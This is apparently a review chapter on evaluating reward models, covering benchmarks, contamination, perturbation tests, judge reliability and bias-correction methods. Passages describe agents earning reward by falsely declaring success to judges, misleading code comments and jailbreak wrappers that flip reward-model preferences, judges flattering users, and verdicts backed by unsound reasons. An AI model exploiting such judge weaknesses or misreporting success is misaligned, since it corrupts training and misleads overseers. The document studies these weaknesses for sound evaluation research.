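A benchmark loses its value once most models score near the ceiling set by its label errors. Liu and colleagues found that this had nearly happened to the first RewardBench, where the gaps between current models had become small. Parts of RewardBench 2 are approaching the same state. The leading model gets only eight of the 495 Focus items wrong, so a few faulty labels could decide the ranking at the top. Focus is also the only domain whose finished answers were not filtered.

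A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. The maintainers have frozen the first RewardBench leaderboard, and according to a warning on its Hugging Face page, many of the top models had been trained on contaminated data. The developers did this unintentionally, by using AI-generated training data that overlapped with the benchmark. Fresh prompts like those in RewardBench 2 solve the problem only until developers train on data that includes them.

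Developers can overfit a benchmark without training on its items. If a team trains fifty reward models and releases the one with the highest RewardBench score, part of that score is luck or a quirk of the benchmark and will not carry over to a new test. Malik and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' scores on the two versions of RewardBench. The scores agreed less well for other developers' models than for 120 reward models they had trained themselves without aiming at either version. They take this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to version 1.

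The evidence is suggestive at best. Outside models differ more in architecture and training data, which could also weaken the agreement. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions across 17 of their own models, but they had made three of these deliberately bad by training them on reversed labels. One of the three scored 6% on RewardBench 2, and a few extreme cases like these push a correlation up.

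### Searching for the pairs on which models disagree

In a fixed benchmark, most items are ones on which good reward models agree, and these do nothing to separate them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for the others. They start with a large pool of unlabelled answers, let the reward models score everything, and pay for a judgment only where two models differ most. They first rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and two answers y₁ and y₂ to one prompt, the discrepancy is

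$$D = \big|\,[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\,\big|.$$

If A scores the two answers 0.8 and 0.3 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the differences are +0.5 for A and −0.3 for B, and D is 0.8.

The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from six language-model benchmarks, rewrote them to reduce contamination, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairings of ten reward models, they kept the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of these 450 cases, whereas labelling every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 judgments. A reward model wins a case if it agrees with Claude and its opponent doesn't, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

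This ranking differs greatly from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in the table above, came last with 24.9%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overstate its robustness.

Each agreement rate shows how a model fares against these particular rivals on the most disputed pairs, so a rate of 24.9% does not mean that this model is usually wrong. When two reward models prefer different answers and the judge must pick one, exactly one of the models is right. The ten rates therefore average almost exactly 50%, even if all ten models are excellent. The rescaling may also affect the outcome. If a model gives one answer an extremely low score, the rescaling squeezes its other scores together near the top of the range, and its opponents' largest gaps then mostly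 determine which pairs enter the competition.

The result also depends on the judge's taste. In one example from the paper, two answers both explain that lemmings do not jump off cliffs in groups. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the longer one, which the paper counts as a bias towards short answers. Some readers would side with the Skywork model. However, three researchers voted independently on 200 of the pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time, so unusual preferences on Claude's part can't explain all of the change in the rankings. The rankings also varied little when the team repeated the procedure with different random prompts, whereas rankings from randomly chosen pairs varied much more.

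### Research reports and computer use

Most items in these benchmarks are short enough to read in a few minutes. *DeepResearch RewardBench*, by Liu and colleagues, uses long reports, most of them 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, grouped into 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. Liu and colleagues kept only sets in which the lengths differed by no more than 10%, so that a preference for longer reports would not help a reward model, and removed sets with large quality gaps, which would have been too easy.

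Language-model judges did better here than reward models that return only a number. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 92% of pairs, compared with 68% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On sets of three, GPT-4.1 fell to 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 82% on pairs to 91%. An extra wrong answer can't make a task easier, so the sets of three must differ from the pairs in other ways, and the drop between formats doesn't measure the effect of adding candidates. Shuffling the order of the reports also changed the results by up to 7 points. With only 33 sets of four, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

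Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest overall average, but some of the labels rely on quality scores from a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models may share preferences, and the human check removed only cases where people completely disagreed with the AI scores.

Judges' accuracy on pairs was an average of 25 points lower when they graded each report separately than when they compared reports side by side. They graded most reports 80 or 85, which produced many ties. A developer who needs a separate score for each answer therefore can't assume a judge will be as accurate as it is in comparisons.

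Agents that operate a computer leave even longer records, and evaluators usually judge whether one run succeeded, not which of two is better. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 such runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu, some of them 100 steps long. Agents built on four families of models carried out tasks that people had written and checked. Three annotators read each full record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the computer. The work took about 800 hours.

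The researchers then gave 27 judges the text of each run and its last five screenshots. A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of those on which the annotators had disagreed. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
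| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Answering "fail" every time | 57 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

The last row shows why accuracy alone is misleading on this subset. Since 70% of the hard runs are failures, a judge that labeled every run a failure could match Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the mean of the last two columns, which is 50% for the constant answer and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, because the annotators found these runs the hardest to judge.

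Every judge's most common mistake was to accept a run that had not finished its task, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. This matters for training because an agent can earn reward by declaring success. Sun and colleagues attribute the mistake to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw lowered it by less than half a point. But the text also records what the agent typed, which a good judge needs, and removing the thoughts alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. The experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but it doesn't show how often the agent's claims mislead them.

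Adding judges hardly helps, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the runs, but nobody has a way to tell which one. Judging is also expensive. Judging the full set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, and a training run may need millions of verdicts.

### Right verdicts for faulty reasons

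A generative reward model writes out its reasons, so a tester can check them as well as the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models judging pairs often picked the right answer but gave a flawed critique. In mathematics, models rarely reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often a judge's reasons match those of human raters. They used GPT-5 to split the raters' written explanations from the HelpSteer3 dataset into separate points, and kept items with three to seven points. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another language model matched these with the human points. Each reason could match only one point, so that a vague remark could not count several times. The measure,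 called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons matched.

In one item, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human rater preferred answer B because A never named the product, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, although the rater noted that B left out a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, checked the length, noted the missing name and gave three of the rater's four points. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B for its emoji and for a heading stating that the text was under 100 characters, but did not check the length. If answer A had included the same heading, o3-mini might well have chosen A.

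The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Accuracy and consistency generally rose together, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a system that hides its aims to pass training, and these results contain no evidence of intent.

A judge that reasoned well can still score low, because it may have sound reasons that the rater did not write down. A second human rater might also miss some of the first rater's points, and without a figure for how well two people match, it is hard to know how far 0.4 is from the best achievable result. The comparison between models is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers used a different model to do the matching, and the ranking was similar on creative-writing items that other people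 had annotated.

Training can widen the gap between verdicts and reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained small judges to write a list of criteria, decide which answer is better on each criterion, and then give an overall verdict. They compared a reward for correct overall verdicts alone with one that also covered each criterion, and got these results on HelpSteer3, in percent:

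| Training | Correct verdicts | Match with human criteria | Correct decisions on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Reward for the verdict and each criterion, with reference criteria as a guide | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

When the judges were rewarded only for their verdicts, the verdicts became more accurate but their decisions on individual criteria got worse. Chen and colleagues think the judges learned to pick a winner first and then fill in the criteria to match. To prevent this, they trained a separate model to compare the two answers on a single criterion, without seeing the other criteria or the overall verdict, and rewarded the judges for agreeing with that model.

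On the first RewardBench, the smaller of the two judges scored 83.5% when trained with a reward for the verdict only and 85.3% with the full method. A tester who saw only those scores would have no reason to suspect that one version's decisions on individual criteria were much less reliable than the other's.

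## Changing the inputs to see what the score responds to

A pairwise accuracy test shows how often a reward model picks the labelled answer, but not which features of the answers determine its choice. A reward model that has learned to reward quotations from a rental contract would do well on any test in which the correct answers usually quote a clause. To detect this, a tester can edit the answers and score them again. If the tester rewords both answers or adds a space before every comma, the better answer is still better, so the ranking should stay the same. If the tester changes "three months" to "two months" in a correct answer, that answer becomes wrong and its score should fall.

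A reward model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A model that ranked answers by length alone would keep its ranking when the tester replaced letters with typing errors, because the length would not change. A model whose score changed sharply after every edit would respond to planted errors, but also to harmless changes of wording.

### Edits that should make no difference

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the preference pairs in the first RewardBench. Nine follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answer. Ten imitate noise that might occur in real use, including typing errors, paraphrases written by a language model, and text converted to speech and transcribed back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

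Most transformations change both answers in the same way. Stray quotation marks, for example, may make both answers worse, but the ranking should stay the same even if the scores change. The researchers measured accuracy before and after each transformation, using only the pairs to which it applied, and reported the difference as the accuracy drop.

This drop is a net figure. If an edit turns 15 correct rankings out of 100 into wrong ones and 3 wrong rankings into correct ones, the drop is 12 points, although 18 rankings changed. Accuracy can even rise, as it did for the reward model QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which went from 71% to 83% when the researchers added phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both answers. Those phrases carry no information about quality, so the rise is also a sign of fragility.

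The ten models in the study were among the highest-ranked on RewardBench in December 2024. Some results for three of them follow, in percent before and after each change. The asterisk marks a language-model judge.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
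| Prompt written in a letter-shifting cipher | 91 → 66 | 79 → 60 | 95 → 86 |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Code: "# bad" after every line of both answers | 93 → 93 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| Code: "# bad" in the right answer, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
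| Mathematics: answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

Some of these drops are easier to excuse than others. A paraphrase can lose a fact or repair a clumsy sentence, so part of that drop may reflect real changes in quality. The cipher also tests whether the model can decode the prompt. But a Latin "e" and a Cyrillic "е" look the same to a reader, and two of the three models dropped by more than 30 points after that substitution.

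The code comments show most clearly what the models were using. When both programs carried the comment "# bad", two models were as accurate as before. When the comments were wrong, all three usually preferred the broken program labelled "good". The comments don't affect what a program does, and a policy could easily learn to write them.

In the safety items, the researchers wrapped harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, which people write to stop language models from refusing. The judge Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B preferred the refusal 91% of the time on the original items, but only 8% of the time with one of the four jailbreaks. The same text hardly affected other models. Robustness varied so much that, among models that output only a number, the most accurate one on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 transformed versions.

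### The boxed answers in RewardBench

In the mathematics items of the first RewardBench, formatting alone reveals which answer is labeled as chosen. Every chosen answer puts its final result in a LaTeX box, and every rejected answer gives its result under the heading "Answer". A program that only looked for the box would score 100% on these items.

Wu and colleagues swapped the formats of the two answers but kept their reasoning. One item asks for angle B of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The angle opposite a diameter is 90°, so angle B is 180° − 90° − 14° = 76°. The rejected answer mistakes B for the right angle and gives 90°. After the swap, the correct 76° is under the heading and the wrong 90° is in the box.

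The swap cut the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from above 95% to 73%, so the format must have decided the ranking in at least a fifth of the pairs. The model also used other features, since relying on the box alone would have cut its accuracy to zero. Another reward model, InternLM2-20B, scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it. The artefact therefore raised only some models' scores, which distorts comparisons between models. The reliance on format may come from training data that overlapped with the benchmark, a problem the leaderboard's maintainers have warned about.

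### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less fragile. They used a language model, Llama-3-70B, to paraphrase each answer in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and trained a reward model r to reduce

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where s is the human rating of answer y, ỹ is the paraphrase, and α sets the weight of the second term. In the main experiments α was 10. Suppose the human rating is 3.0, and the model gives the answer 2.8 and the paraphrase 2.5. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.09, or 0.9, so most of the correction goes into bringing the two scores together.

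The table compares this reward model with one that had ordinary training on the same ratings, in percent:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs, ordinary training | Original pairs, paraphrase training | Transformed pairs, ordinary training | Transformed pairs, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
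| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The method roughly halved the accuracy drop on Chat Hard, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. In Safety, the new model did worse on both the original and transformed pairs, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals. The real gains are the 3 to 4 points on transformed pairs in the other three categories. They are encouraging because training used only paraphrases, while the test included many other changes. Treating the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same rating, without the second term, helped less.

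Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on where it came from. Wu and colleagues consider the transformed pairs a better guide to quality, since a model can score well on the original pairs by exploiting artefacts. But a model that gave every answer the same score would also reduce the second term to zero, so weighting that term heavily can suppress useful distinctions. In best-of-64 selection, answers chosen by the new model won up to 59% of comparisons with those chosen by the ordinary one. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases.

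### Small errors in plain and elaborate answers

A test with planted errors needs wrong answers that look as good as the right ones. If a strong language model writes the better answer and a weak one writes the worse answer, a reward model can tell them apart by style. For *RM-Bench* (2024), Liu, Yao and colleagues took both answers from GPT-4o for most of the benchmark's prompts, which number about 1,300. For the chat prompts, they showed GPT-4o examples of corrupted sentences to get it to insert a factual error, and people checked that the error was there. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that was correct and one that failed an automatic check. The safety prompts include harmless requests that only sound alarming and harmful ones that a model should refuse. An uncensored version of Llama wrote the wrong answers to the harmful requests.

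One example question is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer gives quantum superposition as the principle it illustrates, and the wrong one gives entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The wrong answer scored 4.66 when it ended with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

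Planted errors can come with clues that give them away. Chen and colleagues trained their judges partly on pairs of programs, one working and one with a deliberate bug. The dataset's makers removed comments about the bugs so that a model could not identify the broken program without reading the code.

RM-Bench gives each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The tester compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to answers to the tenant's question, where "three months" is correct:

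| Style | "Three months" | "Two months" |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Detailed | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The grid below has correct answers in the rows and wrong ones in the columns. A 1 means the correct answer scores higher.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct, detailed** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
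| **Correct, Markdown** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style, and here it is 100%. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is more elaborate, and it is also 100%. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and it is 0%. When the style is held fixed, the error always lowers the score, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while changing the style from concise to Markdown raises it by more than a full point. A reward model that can detect errors can therefore still have low hard accuracy, so normal accuracy is the better measure of error detection.

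On the full benchmark, each cell holds the share of prompts for which the correct answer wins. These were some of the results in October 2024, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
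| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| Scoring by style alone | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The last row shows the scores of a hypothetical model that always prefers the more elaborate answer and guesses when the styles match. RM-Mistral-7B is close to that pattern. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct does better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests that it prefers plain answers. The direction and strength of a style preference can be seen in the gap between easy and hard accuracy, but not in the average. The top two models differ by 0.1 points on average but by 6.4 points on hard comparisons.

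Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 95.7% on safety, where the two answers differ plainly, but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Its hard accuracy on those two subjects was about 30%. In one code item, the broken program uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds some halves towards zero, but the task requires rounding them away from zero. A reward model cannot run either program, so it must have learned how the function rounds to prefer the right one.

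Styles are not perfectly matched in the chat items. According to the length statistics in RM-Bench, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, with or without Markdown. A reward model that favors longer answers is therefore at a disadvantage even in some of the "normal" comparisons. In mathematics and code, the lengths are nearly equal.

### Why an edit changes more than intended

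To measure how a reward model responds to a feature such as a cheerful tone, a tester could compare the average scores of cheerful and gloomy answers in a dataset, but the gloomy answers may also contain more typing errors. The tester could instead have a language model rewrite each answer in the opposite tone, but the rewriter often corrects the typing errors too, so the two versions differ in more than tone.

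Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The language model first changes the tone and then changes it back, and the tester compares the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. For an answer y that starts out cheerful, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(\text{cheerful rewrite of the gloomy rewrite of } y\big) - r\big(\text{gloomy rewrite of } y\big).$$

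Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for cheerfulness and 0.4 for clean spelling. A cheerful answer with typing errors scores 1.0. A gloomy rewrite that also corrects the spelling loses 0.5 and gains 0.4, so it scores 0.9. Comparing it with the original would make cheerfulness seem worth only 0.1. A second rewrite, cheerful and correctly spelled, scores 1.4. The two rewrites differ only in tone, so the 0.5 difference between their scores is the correct value for cheerfulness.

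Reber and colleagues proved that the average of these differences is correct if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their contribution to the score simply adds to that of everything else. Correcting spelling probably meets the first condition, since a language model does it whichever way it is changing the tone. Rewrites that change length often don't meet it, because the rewriter may add facts to make an answer longer and remove them to make it shorter. The estimate then still includes the effect of those facts.

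### Length, formatting, jargon and flattery

Even a clean edit doesn't show that a reward model's preference is a fault, because people may share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared reward models with human raters on the same edited answers. They used the double-rewriting method to exaggerate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair of answers. They tested four reward models trained on one large preference collection, as well as three language-model judges.

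They report skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority. Both are needed because a model can have a strong preference that people share. The reward models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases. Their preference for longer answers was much weaker, at about 60%, but conflicted with human choices more often. The models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time.

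The language-model judges chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models favored it no more often than people did. This doesn't rule out a problem with flattery in the reward models, because people's own liking for agreement may be part of it, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The miscalibration figures, which average 39.4% over the five features, partly reflect disagreement among the raters. Some edits also change the substance of an answer. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, which are helping the heart, strengthening muscles and reducing stress. The long answer is badly written, but it adds that the exercise should be aerobic, such as jogging, for at least 30 minutes a day, and a reader might reasonably want that detail.

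The training data is part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its training loss by learning to favor structure and jargon, even if raters chose those answers for other reasons.

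To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. After further training on the edited pairs, miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The correction went too far for two features. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original reward models' preference for these features was no stronger than people's. The new pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, so they train the model to penalize lists, when the aim is for it to score the content regardless of format. A developer should therefore measure people's preference for a feature before correcting the model's.

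### Training on causal rubrics

Correcting biases one at a time works only for biases that someone has thought to look for. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead try to list what makes an answer good and train the reward model to respond to that and little else, using a method called Crome. They call features such as accuracy and relevance "causal" because changing them changes the quality of the answer. "Spurious" features, such as length in many cases, only tend to accompany quality in the data.

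A language model first identifies the causal features for a question. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse, for example by introducing a factual error. The edit is meant to leave everything else unchanged, and the better version is labeled as preferred. These pairs train the reward model to respond to real differences, but an edit can also change other features, which is the problem RATE addresses. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer.

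Srivastava and colleagues handle this without another rewrite. They take the same two answers, put them under an unrelated question, and label them a tie. Two answers about notice periods are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread. If one still scores higher, the reason must be something other than how well it answers the question. For a tie, the training loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

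where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The researchers also tried paraphrases as ties, but a paraphrase can alter the content by accident. Reusing finished answers avoids that risk.

In one set of experiments, a model called Gemma-3-27B wrote the edited answers. Crome was compared with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons unconnected with the prompt:

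| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

The ordinary model kept 74% of its accuracy on the transformed pairs, RRM kept 78% and Crome kept 80%. Crome's advantage over RRM therefore comes mostly from being more accurate on the original pairs, and only a little from losing less accuracy on the transformed ones. But unlike Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training, Crome improved accuracy on both kinds of pair. On Chat Hard, however, RRM scored higher, at 72.0% to Crome's 68.8%.

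The method depends on the language model that names the causal features, so if that model misses something that matters to users, the edits will not train the reward model to respond to it. The reward model could also learn from the tie pairs to give irrelevant answers equal scores and still favour longer ones among relevant answers. The results on reWordBench suggest that training on ties does carry over to relevant answers to some extent.

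*RightDiff* (2026) applies a related idea to generative reward models. A language model lists the differences between two answers and marks which ones matter. It also writes the grading criteria without seeing the answers, which should make it harder to fit the criteria to a winner it has already picked. The training set excludes examples whose quoted evidence does not appear word for word in the answers.

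### Values inherited from the base model

Some prompts have no correct answer to damage, but the scores can still reveal a preference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer, which gives a complete ranking of one-token answers. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

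The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. It used word lists from psychology for two broad groups of values: agency, which includes success and ability, and communion, which includes love and friendship. Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. The pattern flipped for questions about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

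The same difference appears in the probabilities that the base models assign to these words before any reward training. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings to see how much of the difference survives. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and that amount did not close the gap between either of them and a third family, Qwen. Two models from other developers still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved the bias too.

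These are one-word answers to unusual questions, so the effect on a long answer about tax law may be small, though earlier work cited in the paper found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. The finding still matters for testing because two reward models can score similarly on RewardBench and differ consistently on questions the benchmark doesn't include. It also means that a reward model's preferences don't come only from raters' choices. To find the other sources, a developer can keep the preference data the same and change the base model.

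### Memorized traces of the dataset

A tester can also change the training data and keep the answers fixed. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the runs and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorization is

$$M = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}),$$

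where P is the average probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. If that is 0.9 when the pair was in training and 0.4 when it was not, M is 0.5, and the model has memorized the pair without learning a rule that covers it. If both are 0.9, it has learned something general, though not necessarily something about quality.

In the PRISM dataset, 21 language models wrote the answers, and which of them wrote an answer was one of the strongest predictors of how the reward model behaved. The reward model wasn't told who wrote each answer, so it must have picked this up from the text. It scored some writers higher than others, in line with what people in the dataset liked on average. When a usually favoured writer lost a comparison, the reward model often got that pair wrong unless it had seen the pair in training. Favouring better writers is useful on average because they produce better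 answers more often, but it fails when a weaker writer gives the better answer, which is when a reward model is most needed.

In the second dataset, Community, all the answers to a prompt came from one language model, which removed this clue. On this dataset, the reward model did noticeably worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers suspect that the reward model had memorized traces of that wave.

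The reward models also showed the familiar preferences for length and compliance. They predicted the rater's choice well on unseen pairs when the chosen answer was longer or did what the user asked. When the rater had preferred a short answer or a refusal, they tended to need training on that particular pair to predict the choice. This fits the results from RM-Bench, where models often failed to score a plain correct answer above an elaborate wrong one.

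The study shows which features correlate with memorization but not what happens inside the model, and five held-out runs per pair give only rough estimates. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter model, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

A random split between training and test pairs would miss these traces, because the same language models and users appear in both sets. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out all the answers from certain language models, or all the pairs from certain groups of users. If accuracy falls sharply on answers from a language model that was held out, part of the reward model's earlier accuracy came from recognizing the language models it was trained on.

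## Checking whether test scores predict the trained model

Developers who test reward models usually want to know which one will produce the best policy. The sure way to find out is to train a policy with each candidate, but a training run can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Scoring an average eight-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. The benchmark is useful for this purpose only if reward models that score higher also produce better policies. Researchers who have checked this describe the relationship as anything from "weak" to "highly correlated", although their numbers differ less than those words suggest.

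### How these studies work

Researchers score a set of reward models on the test. They then use each reward model to select answers from the same language model, or to train that language model, with the same prompts and settings. Finally, they measure the quality of the resulting answers in some other way and calculate how well it correlates with the test scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Both range from −1 to 1.

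Each reward model gives one data point in the correlation, however many prompts the test contains. If a study trains nine policies, one per reward model, and finds a correlation of 0.77, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Best-of-N studies can include over a hundred reward models because they don't require training a policy, so their correlations are much more precise.

### Reward models with deliberately damaged labels

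In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a different share of the pairs for each model. They treated each model in turn as a simulated ground truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. A substitute's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that it ranked in the same order as the ground-truth model.

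The outcome they wanted to predict was policy regret, the quality lost by training on the substitute instead of on the true standard. Their practical measure of it is the normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{sub}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where J is a policy's average true score, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing the substitute and the true standard with identical settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 2.0, training on the true standard raises this to 6.0, and training on the substitute raises it to 5.0. The ratio is 3/4, so the substitute delivered three-quarters of the possible gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 0 means that training achieved nothing, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse.

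The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. For best-of-N, they sampled 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts, and for PPO, they trained without a KL penalty.
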